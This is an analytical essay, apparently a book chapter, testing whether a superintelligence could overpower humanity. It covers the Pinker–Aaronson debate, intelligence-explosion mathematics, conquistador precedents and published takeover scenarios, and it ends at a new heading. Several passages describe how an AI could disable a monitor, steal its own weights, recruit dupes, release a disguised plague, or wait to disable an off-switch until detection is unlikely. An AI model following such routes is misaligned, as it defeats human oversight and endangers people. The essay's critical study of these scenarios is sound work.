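Defenders of the doom argument sometimes answer objections with a definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the common objection that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

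Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underestimates a superintelligence, which by definition greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. They conclude that it would probably find ways to get resources without human assistance, for example by trading on financial markets or swaying public opinion. But the definition covers only cognitive performance, and cognitive skill alone doesn't repair power lines. Their examples are also ways of getting human assistance, since money and persuasion work by inducing people to do things. The examples could support a reasonable argument about how an AI would recruit helpers, but they don't show that it could manage without them.

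Critics who say that doom arguments assume too much may mean that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, that it is coherent but impossible to build, or that someone could build it but it would not be powerful enough to prevail over humanity. Pinker has defended versions of all three claims, most fully in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in summer 2022.

### Einstein, a thousand times faster

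Aaronson published the first round of his debate with Steven Pinker on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Aaronson works on quantum computing and was about to spend a year at OpenAI thinking about the theory of AI safety. Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so engineers would build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

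Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he offered an example he thought almost anyone would accept: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given everything the real Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added similar versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. If thinking is a kind of computation, as Aaronson assumed, a detailed enough simulation of a brain could in principle do this. He didn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains. He used the example only to show that whether superintelligence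 is possible is a question for engineers and not for philosophers.

Pinker answered that Aaronson was treating intelligence as an "undefined superpower", and that the example postponed defining it. He pointed out that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein made little progress in quantum physics in later life, and his remedy for the danger of nuclear war was a world government. A machine that gave the same advice in seconds would not be any wiser. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much with discovery, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. For instance, if every extra symbol in a theory multiplies the possibilities by ten, a searcher who is a thousand times faster can cover theories only three symbols longer in the same time.

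Aaronson called this a switcheroo, and he seems right. Pinker's calculation applies to a machine that tries theories one after another, but Aaronson had imagined speeding up an AI that already had Einstein's talent for ignoring nearly all the wrong ones.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on the blog, offered a better objection. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. The likely result is thousands of mediocre papers. Since such a man might have had as high an IQ as Einstein, Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius. He accepted that a faster Einstein would have produced his famous papers in about a week, but doubted that anyone could know how much more would have followed. Aaronson thought it would be strange and radical to claim that a thousand extra years with access to modern knowledge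 would add almost nothing. Both are guessing about something that has never happened, but Davis's example does show that greater speed doesn't necessarily bring greater achievement.

Pinker's last point was that gathering evidence from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials takes time, "with data accumulating at a rate set by the world". Aaronson had partly conceded this, since his simulated Einstein has to wait what feels to it like an excruciatingly long time for human physicists to run its experiments. The real Einstein worked out general relativity mostly at his desk, but astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test the theory by measuring how the sun bends starlight.

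### Superman and the perpetual motion machine

Aaronson and Pinker debated whether superintelligence is like a superpower in their second round, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker himself defends the use of *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ tests because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. If *g* measures something real, perhaps a machine could have far more of it than any person.

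Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among people and cannot be extrapolated beyond them. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine also tends to have better suspension, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to work out how to build a supercar. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, because simple programs could already beat people at recalling digits and several other parts of the test.

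He then compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and would recognise it on sight, but it doesn't follow that a single advanced physiology produces all these abilities, or that athletes could gain them by taking more steroids. Machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays use different technologies. Superman will never exist, because people imagined him without asking how his powers would work.

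Aaronson noticed that this changed the subject. He calls an idea coherent if we could recognise an example of it. By that test a perpetual motion machine is coherent, unlike a square circle, because anyone could recognise a wheel that turned forever without fuel, even though physics forbids it. If people could recognise a superintelligence, as Pinker now seemed to grant, the question was whether anyone could physically build one, and Aaronson saw no reason why not. The width of the birth canal, the need to move and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution never shaped it for number theory. It would be surprising if the brain were close to the best that physics allows.

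Pinker objected that a concept isn't useful to science just because we could recognise an example of it, and said that superintelligence corresponds to "no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson replied that the same was true of the computer before anyone had built one. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one device that plays music, keeps a calendar, orders food and does difficult sums, since these tasks have nothing obvious in common. He would have been wrong to conclude that no machine could ever do them all, even though each task was hard.

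Pinker's counterexample was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s but nobody has made, because it would be very difficult and not much use. He also thought driverless cars were years if not decades away. Aaronson thought the best of them were already nearly as safe as human drivers, and they now carry paying passengers in several cities. A list of forecasts can't settle the general question, because some technologies arrive and others don't. But Aaronson is right that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Pinker's real complaint is that the word doesn't explain how the machine would work, and it can be meaningful without doing so.

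The complaint has more force when a writer shifts between meanings of intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence in his book on the subject. One is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, and another is a quantity measured along a single dimension. The definition used here requires only the first. But anyone who says that each AI will be 10% more intelligent than the last is treating intelligence as a quantity, and the best-known account of how superintelligence would arise does this too.

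### From a clever machine to a cleverer one

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argues that nobody has explained how to build a superintelligence. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes an interview in which Yudkowsky explained at length why such machines would be deadly but, according to Newport, never said how anyone would make one. Newport compares this to a scientist lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, whose audience would want to know why he thought anyone was about to clone one. He suspects that people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived began to assume, after ChatGPT, that it would.

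A safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replied under the post that a lecture on fences would be a very good idea if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and many of the field's founders warned that it might kill everyone. He also thought that brains show superintelligence is possible, since they run on some sort of algorithm, and engineers who discovered it could run it faster and on a larger scale. Planning for a danger doesn't require proof that it will arrive, but the plan isn't evidence that it will, so Newport can reasonably ask for that evidence separately.

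Newport says that nearly everyone in these circles, when pressed, falls back on the idea that a slightly superhuman AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still. He calls this a sleight of hand. The idea goes back to an argument I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", an often forgotten condition that appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

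Good's definition concerns only thinking, so it doesn't assume that the machine would have power. But his argument shows only that the machine would be a better designer than people, not how much better its first successor would be or how long that successor would take to build. To conclude that there would be an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers added the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation, which he called the proportionality thesis. Yampolskiy points out this assumption in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh.

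Walsh had rejected the assumption a year earlier in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He observed that AI research tends to solve the easier problems first and then slow down. A machine could go on improving itself forever without becoming much more capable. If it starts with a score of 100 and gains 50 points in the first generation, 25 in the next, then 12.5, and so on, it will never reach 200. If instead it gained 10% in every generation, it would be nearly eleven times as capable after 25 generations. Walsh also cites the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that problems get harder as a field advances and called this the "complexity brake".

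This is a good reason not to take an intelligence explosion for granted, but it doesn't show where improvement would stop. If a machine stopped improving at twice the ability of the best human scientists, it would fall short of the explosion Good described. It would still be a superintelligence, though, and its owners could run as many copies of it as they could afford.

### Could one brain design a better brain?

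François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a different argument against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He holds that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and that people are currently limited by their environment rather than their brains. A better brain on its own would therefore achieve less than one might think.

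Chollet also argued from history that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than its own in one lifetime. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he said that none of the billions of human brains that have ever existed had done so.

That seems true, but no single human brain could design and build an airliner either. Large groups of people who share tools and written knowledge build them, as Chollet's own theory of intelligence would predict. An AI company's systems should therefore be compared with a research community. The company can run many copies of a model at once, let them exchange results, and give them the written knowledge of the civilisation that, according to Chollet, accounts for most human thinking.

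Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer. In an interview called *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says self-improvement in systems is "absolutely a real thing". But he argues that it doesn't normally lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. When a factory doubles the speed of its assembly line, for example, the paint shop soon can't keep up.

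Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorems, has also written against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, artificial agents will become able to improve their own intelligence, which will then grow at a rapidly accelerating rate and soon make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. He thinks people concerned about AI would do better to focus on problems with stronger evidence, such as bias, lack of transparency and disruption of the labour market.

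Someone could reject every part of this hypothesis about speed and size and still expect superintelligence after decades of ordinary research. But a slow arrival would make the capability premise much harder to establish, because people would have years to study each generation of machines, pass laws, strengthen computer security and build rival systems.

### What would an explosion require?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the mathematics of how quickly AI could improve. In many recent models, an AI system's capability, *A*, improves at a rate of *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential, like money at compound interest. If *r* is between 0 and 1, growth still speeds up, but it is slower than exponential. If *r* is greater than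 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, and the graph of capability would become a vertical line.

Ord doubts that anyone who uses such models believes in infinite capability. The models would stop being accurate at some point, just as a population of rabbits stops growing exponentially when it runs out of grass. But they could stay accurate for long enough for a system to become far more capable.

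Whether *r* is above 1 depends on two opposing effects. In the economist Charles Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because they duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the AI version of the model, a more efficient system provides more research labour on the same computers. Ord shows that *r* equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, growth explodes when β is 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) but not when β is 0.9 (*r* = 0.8). The dispute between Good and Walsh therefore depends partly on the values of λ and β.

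Ord notes that these models measure efficiency rather than intelligence, because nobody knows how to measure intelligence. They therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its quality, which is like having a great many copies of Davis's mediocre scientist. Ord regards the models as something like a lower bound, because the systems could also spend their effort on becoming more intelligent.

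Ord's main contribution concerns what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one system to its successor. He proves that growth can't become vertical unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If designing, training and checking a new system always takes at least three months, for example, there can be at most four generations a year. If each were twice as capable as the last, capability would grow sixteenfold in a year, which is extremely fast but not vertical. Ord also finds formulas for growth that outpaces any exponential but never becomes vertical, a possibility that earlier models of this kind had left out.

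That result rules out the most extreme scenario, in which a machine becomes godlike within hours, but it is less reassuring about a sixteenfold improvement in a year. Ord warns that rapid self-improvement could outpace safety research, deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems, and turn a company's lead of a few months over its rivals into an enormous gap in ability.

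### Waiting for the world

Pinker is right that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", and simple arithmetic shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If a machine thinks 1,000 times faster, the project takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000 of its original time.

| Time spent waiting at first | What the machine changes | Overall speed-up |
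|---|---|---|
| 60% | Thinks 1,000 times faster | About 1.7 times |
| 60% | Thinks 1,000 times faster and needs half the experiments | About 3.3 times |
| 10% | Thinks 1,000 times faster | About 9.9 times |

If a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would cut the thinking to about a day and a half, but the project would still take six years. Thinking a million times faster would save only that day and a half. The machine would gain far more by doing without some of the experiments, perhaps by choosing them better or getting more from old data. If it needed only a sixth of them, the project would take about one year instead of ten.

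In Naam's story about the chip factory, which Pinker quotes in the Popular Science extract, *w* is large because the new design has to wait for a factory. In Ord's terms, this keeps the generation time long. The story has less force against software improvements, which an AI could try out on the chips it already has. It also doesn't show that an AI would be helpless without its own factory. Pinker's brain in a vat is powerless only if nobody will cooperate with it, and people regularly work for strangers who pay them. Chip manufacturers, for example, already make designs for customers they have never met, and would have no obvious reason to turn away one with an excellent product and plenty of money.

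Amodei discussed the same limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A farm with one tractor gains little from hiring a tenth driver, and Amodei proposed asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He expected experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics to limit what intelligence could do, though he thought an intelligent system would gradually find ways around some of these limits. He forecast that AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. This roughly tenfold speed-up fits either a field where waiting takes only 10% of the time or one where waiting takes much more but the AI can skip most of the experiments.

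A tenfold increase in the pace of science would transform the world, but it would leave an AI far from omnipotent. How much it would help an AI in a conflict depends on its opponents, who also have to wait for their experiments and would start with nearly all the laboratories. Waiting also takes up more of the time in some activities than in others. A new drug has to go through trials in human bodies, whereas the agents at Hugging Face found a way in and used it within days. An AI would have its greatest advantage in work done entirely on computers, so showing that it couldn't quickly cure cancer doesn't show that it would be slow to rob a bank.

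### Six cognitive superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out to identify the abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, lists six.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents |
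| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support and steering people's decisions |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

An AI wouldn't have to start with all six. If it were superb at AI research but hopeless with people, it could give itself social skills. A brilliant manipulator that programmed poorly could persuade human researchers to improve it. Money from business or theft could pay for whatever else was missing. Bostrom makes a similar claim about three forms that superintelligence might take: a faster mind, a group of many minds that work well together, and a mind of higher quality. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, they are good at different tasks but have the same "indirect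 reach", because each could eventually build the others.

Bostrom's argument is properly conditional, since it names the abilities and says what each is for. But he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that can out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone else combined will presumably win, so the conclusion follows largely from the definition. The time needed to get from one ability to the others also varies. Transferring money between accounts is quick, but human researchers whom an AI has persuaded to help it still work at human speed. Other people would also be using AI systems, possibly ones nearly as good, which makes it harder for any single system to outdo everybody.

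The writer Richard Hanania argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, so even a very clever machine might struggle to predict politics well enough to rise to power. His readers persuaded him that he was partly wrong. Controlling a country may require a subtle understanding of how millions of people will react, but an agent that only wants people out of the way has a much easier task. A president can kill millions with nuclear weapons without knowing anything about them individually. Another reader suggested that returns vary by field. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses can't get better at it, while an investor might profit from almost any amount of extra intelligence.

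The evidence on specific methods shows that killing everyone is harder than some of these readers supposed. But they were right that a doom argument needs only an AI whose abilities are enough for its particular plan, not one that excels at everything. Even a large enough collection of Pinker's gadgets might provide those abilities.

### Humans and gorillas

Defenders of the capability premise often point to what intelligence has done for humans. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to its ingenious brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. His book *Superintelligence* adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate might one day depend on machines in the same way.

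In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis accepts that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity preceded humanity's rise. But he notes that a much larger increase had occurred earlier, during the long evolution leading to humans, without bringing comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with us as a person compares with a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared with a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain, but it doesn't control the world or the lives of mice.

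People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but no farms, writing or metal tools. Nearly everything that makes gorillas depend on humans, from rifles to national parks, came later, as each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. One member of the reading group concluded that intelligence alone doesn't bring extreme power. Another replied that even Stone Age people had spread over most of the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Intelligence apparently gave humans some advantage at once and a much greater one after thousands of years of accumulating knowledge.

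Culture could make an AI either weaker or stronger than the animal analogy suggests. If power comes from accumulated culture, a single brilliant machine would be as limited as a brilliant person among hunter-gatherers. But much of human culture is written down, and language models learn from it in training. Copying a model also passes on what it knows much faster than twenty years of school. Models can't get the physical part of civilisation by reading, such as ports, mines and power stations, or the skills that workers have never written down.

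The gorilla comparison is also imperfect because gorillas didn't design us. They couldn't test early humans, read our thoughts as we planned, or cut off our energy supply. People have all these advantages over the machines they build, and proponents of the doom argument have to explain why people would lose them.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Human history offers comparisons between equally intelligent groups. In a 2020 post, *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes forecasts about AI, argued that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show that a takeover doesn't require being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He was answering people who thought that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources would need godlike technology to become that strong.

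Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons and 13 boats against 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years. None of them had anything like a modern army. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said the conquistadors' guns took two minutes to reload, they mostly fought with swords, and many Spaniards gave up steel armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

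These figures leave out most of Cortés's army. Between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fought on his side, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army or less. Many of the warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city whose people were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans saw themselves as using foreigners to defeat an old enemy. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

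Smallpox also helped Cortés. It killed people on every side and threw the country into chaos, and his opponents lost many soldiers and much of their chain of command. Historians disagree about how much it contributed to his victory. Disease can't explain the Portuguese victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But Albuquerque mostly took ports and trade routes, which is much less than conquering an empire.

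Kokotajlo also chose conquerors who succeeded. When a listener asked about failures, he said that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. Anyone using these cases to estimate an AI's chances would have to count the failed expeditions too.

The conquistador analogy gives little support to the idea that intelligence alone brings power. Nobody has shown that Cortés was more intelligent than the Aztec emperor. He had ships, steel and horses that many earlier generations had developed. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won because of their technology, and guesses that cunning learned from earlier conquests also helped. Both are products of accumulated culture, as Chollet would expect. The conquests suggest that a small group can win without being cleverer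 than its opponents if it has somewhat better tools, more experience and a divided enemy.

Kokotajlo argues that conquest is largely a matter of diplomacy. A conqueror persuades some people to obey him, uses them to defeat others, and grows stronger with each victory. An AI could do the same by offering its services to a government, a company or a rebel movement that wanted an advantage over its rivals. It wouldn't need to start out stronger than all of humanity, which answers one version of the objection that doom scenarios assume unlimited power.

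The Spanish also relied on the people they had conquered. They left many local rulers in place and used existing systems of tribute and labour, because they needed people to work the land and the mines. An AI that took over with human help would also need people until machines could do the work, so this history is a better guide to how humanity might lose control than to how it might die out. It also shows that such a takeover could fail if people refused to help, since Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans.

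## Takeover scenarios and the powers they grant

An AI trying to take over the world would start without the ships, steel and Tlaxcalan allies that Cortés had. Several writers have described step by step what it might use instead. Their scenarios make it easier to see which powers the doom argument assumes, because readers can notice where a story doesn't explain how the AI got from one step to the next.

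Stories can also mislead, because each new detail makes a plan easier to picture but less likely to succeed. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has a 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, chance of working. Writers usually reply that their plan is only one of many. Twenty independent plans with a 10% chance each would give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But the plans wouldn't be independent if they all required the AI to escape its developer's notice, and an AI that got caught trying one plan might never get to try another.

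The oldest scenario compared here is the nanotechnology route in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about the sheer number of AIs in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in April 2025. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares told the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In two other accounts, people give up power bit by bit. These are "What Failure Looks Like", a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

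| Scenario | Motive | Abilities granted | How the AI acquires them | Route to physical power | Human cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology (2008) | Any goal that uses matter | Designing molecular machines almost without trial and error | Improving itself | Proteins ordered by post | Laboratories that fill the orders and one person to mix them |
| "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) | Targets that are easy to measure, or a learned taste for influence | Competence at ordinary work | Normal commercial progress | Jobs and institutions that people hand over | Nearly everyone's |
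| Human-level copies (2022) | Hostility, which Karnofsky assumes | Human skill in hundreds of millions of copies | The developer runs them on the computers that trained the first | Hidden bases, robots and weapons | Companies that use AI widely, and allies who rent property |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Unintended goals from training | Superhuman research, strategy, persuasion and weapons design | AI systems take over AI research | Robot factories that the government wants | Willing use by companies, government and the army |
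| Sable (2025) | Strange goals from training | A sudden leap in reasoning, then hacking and biology | A new way to use more chips | Theft and a plague, then robots or nanotechnology | Dupes at first, later most of society |
| "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) | None | Doing most work better or more cheaply than people | Normal commercial progress | Institutions that stop needing people | Nearly everyone's |

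### Proteins by post

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter briefly describes the one-week route to nanotechnology. The AI works out how chains of amino acids fold into proteins, then emails designs to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. It pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials that come back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which follows the AI's instructions and builds better machines. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky imagined these machines as diamond-like bacteria that run on sunlight, drift around the world on the wind, enter everyone's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

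The first step looks easier now than it did in 2008, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most proteins. The chemical objections concern what comes after proteins. From 2001 to 2003, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued against Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology. Smalley said that no machine could put individual atoms in any chosen position. The "fingers" holding them would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build large molecules by positioning smaller ones. Smalley answered that cells do this in water, and asked how a similar system could make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon.

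Bacteria show that self-copying molecular machines are possible, and Smalley didn't show otherwise. But bacteria have had billions of years to evolve and still haven't consumed everything else on Earth. The nanotechnology scenario needs machines that are much tougher and faster than anything alive, and nobody has built one or shown how proteins could build one.

The speed is also doubtful. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for Lawfare, summarises how Yudkowsky and Soares now defend that speed. A superintelligence would run computer simulations, extract everything it could from existing data, design machines to work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal but doubts that it would make microscopic self-copying factories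 easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. These methods would reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spends three chapters on a more elaborate story, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in a review on Astral Codex Ten. A company has an AI called Sable, which a new technique called "parallel scaling" makes much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. The company runs Sable on all its chips and gives it hard math problems. It has forbidden Sable to try to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches for signs that it is trying. But Sable drifts into a new way of thinking that gets around the ban, and decides to improve itself and disable the monitoring.

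The company plans to release only a weaker model to the public. Sable knows how the training process works, so it passes its wish to escape, along with instructions, to that model. Copies of the public model contact each other and steal the numbers that make up the AI. They steal cryptocurrency to pay for computers to run it on, and recruit people, including some who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable also starts building robot factories and biological laboratories.

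At this point Sable could make a disease that killed everyone, but then nobody would keep its data centres running. It also avoids becoming fully superintelligent, because it isn't sure that a cleverer version would share its goals. (Salib gives the same reason for thinking that a rational AI might not want to improve itself.) So it releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable huge amounts of computing power and let AI systems do the work of the sick. Sable uses the computing power to solve its own alignment problem and then becomes superintelligent. Once it has enough robots, or has invented nanotechnology, it no longer needs anyone. It then kills people directly or builds so many factories that the waste heat kills them.

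The Sable story is a much better reply to Pinker's "impotent brain in a vat" than the 2008 version. For most of the story, Sable depends on people for electricity, money and computers, and plans accordingly. Nanotechnology appears only near the end, when robots could do the job instead.

Sable's luck is harder to believe, because the scenario depends on other people making a series of mistakes, which Kraus lists. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers hardly test its safety and hundreds of companies adopt it just as casually. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Kraus finds this implausible in a world that would already have seen AI cause job losses, scams and other trouble.

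The Hugging Face attack gives some support to each side. Investigators traced it to AI agents within days, far better than anyone manages in the story. But the attack was over before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

Kraus also draws a list of precautions from the story. Researchers could treat an AI starting to think in a language they can't follow as a warning. Companies could protect their models better, laboratories could refuse suspicious orders, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes. Sable's takeover depends on many steps, and each precaution would make one of them less likely to work, though none would be certain to stop a superintelligence.

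### Then a miracle occurs

The geneticist Preston Estep has compared the doom argument to a Sidney Harris cartoon in which two scientists stand at a blackboard covered with equations. The middle step of the proof is "then a miracle occurs", and one scientist suggests that the other be more explicit there.

The comparison doesn't fit Sable's thefts and plague, which the story describes in some detail, but it does fit parallel scaling. Alexander calls the technique a deus ex machina. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he points out that it turns a story about many competing AIs that improve over years into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate people who worry about AI on exactly this point. If they think such a leap is likely, Alexander says, they should spend more time arguing for it. He helped write *AI 2027*,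 a rival scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he shares their worry and recommends the book.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, makes this her main complaint in *More Was Possible* (2025). She points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives two sentences in its introduction to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks. Yet she thinks much of the book depends on this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, and that nobody can do something so hard without learning from mistakes. But if AI improves gradually, people can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one.

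Collier also points out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Improvement has been fast, but it has followed fairly predictable trends. She adds that Yudkowsky reached his conclusions in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and still holds them now that developers train neural networks on human text. In her view, a theory that stays the same after such a large change isn't based much on evidence.

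Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He is right about the motive premise, since a machine with bad goals would still have them if it were built slowly. But speed matters to the capability premise, because slow improvement would give people time to prepare. A machine that could have beaten the world of 2025 might lose to the world of 2045. Collier seems right that without a sudden leap in capability, the near certainty in the book's title is hard to justify.

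### Before and after

Barnett and colleagues criticize the same weakness with a different argument. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into a period before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a period after, when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but need them to work on the first try in the second.

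Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp division. There are many degrees of power between a helpless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, couldn't easily be switched off, but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity either. If genetic engineering made people cleverer over many generations, the later ones might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be plenty of time to notice problems on the way. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through similar stages, and point out that developers made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

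Yudkowsky and Soares reply in an online appendix that if people tried to enslave baby dragons, it wouldn't matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would eventually band together and kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. This is a fair point about evidence, but the analogy does illustrate a real difficulty, which is easier to see in the off-switch example.

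In that example, the agent leaves the switch alone as long as *q*, its chance of getting caught, is above 9%. Suppose the agent improves a little every month, so that *q* falls from 50% to 40%, then 30%, 20% and 10%. The agent leaves the switch alone throughout, then disables it when *q* falls to 8%. Its behaviour changes all at once even though its ability grew gradually, and five months of good conduct gave no warning. So for there to be a "before" and an "after", Yudkowsky and Soares need an agent that knows when it can win and waits until then, but they don't need a sudden leap in capability.

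An agent that patient might be rare. It has to estimate *q* accurately, want the same thing for months, and never give itself away. The agents at Hugging Face misunderstood the scorer and attacked a company for nothing, and Hägele and colleagues found that models become more erratic over long tasks. Weak systems with bad motives will probably make many clumsy attempts before any system makes a clever one. The clumsy attempts would give developers a chance to learn, as Barnett and colleagues expect. But developers also have to fix the motive, because if they only punish the attempts they catch, they may teach later systems to wait.

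### Losing to a better player

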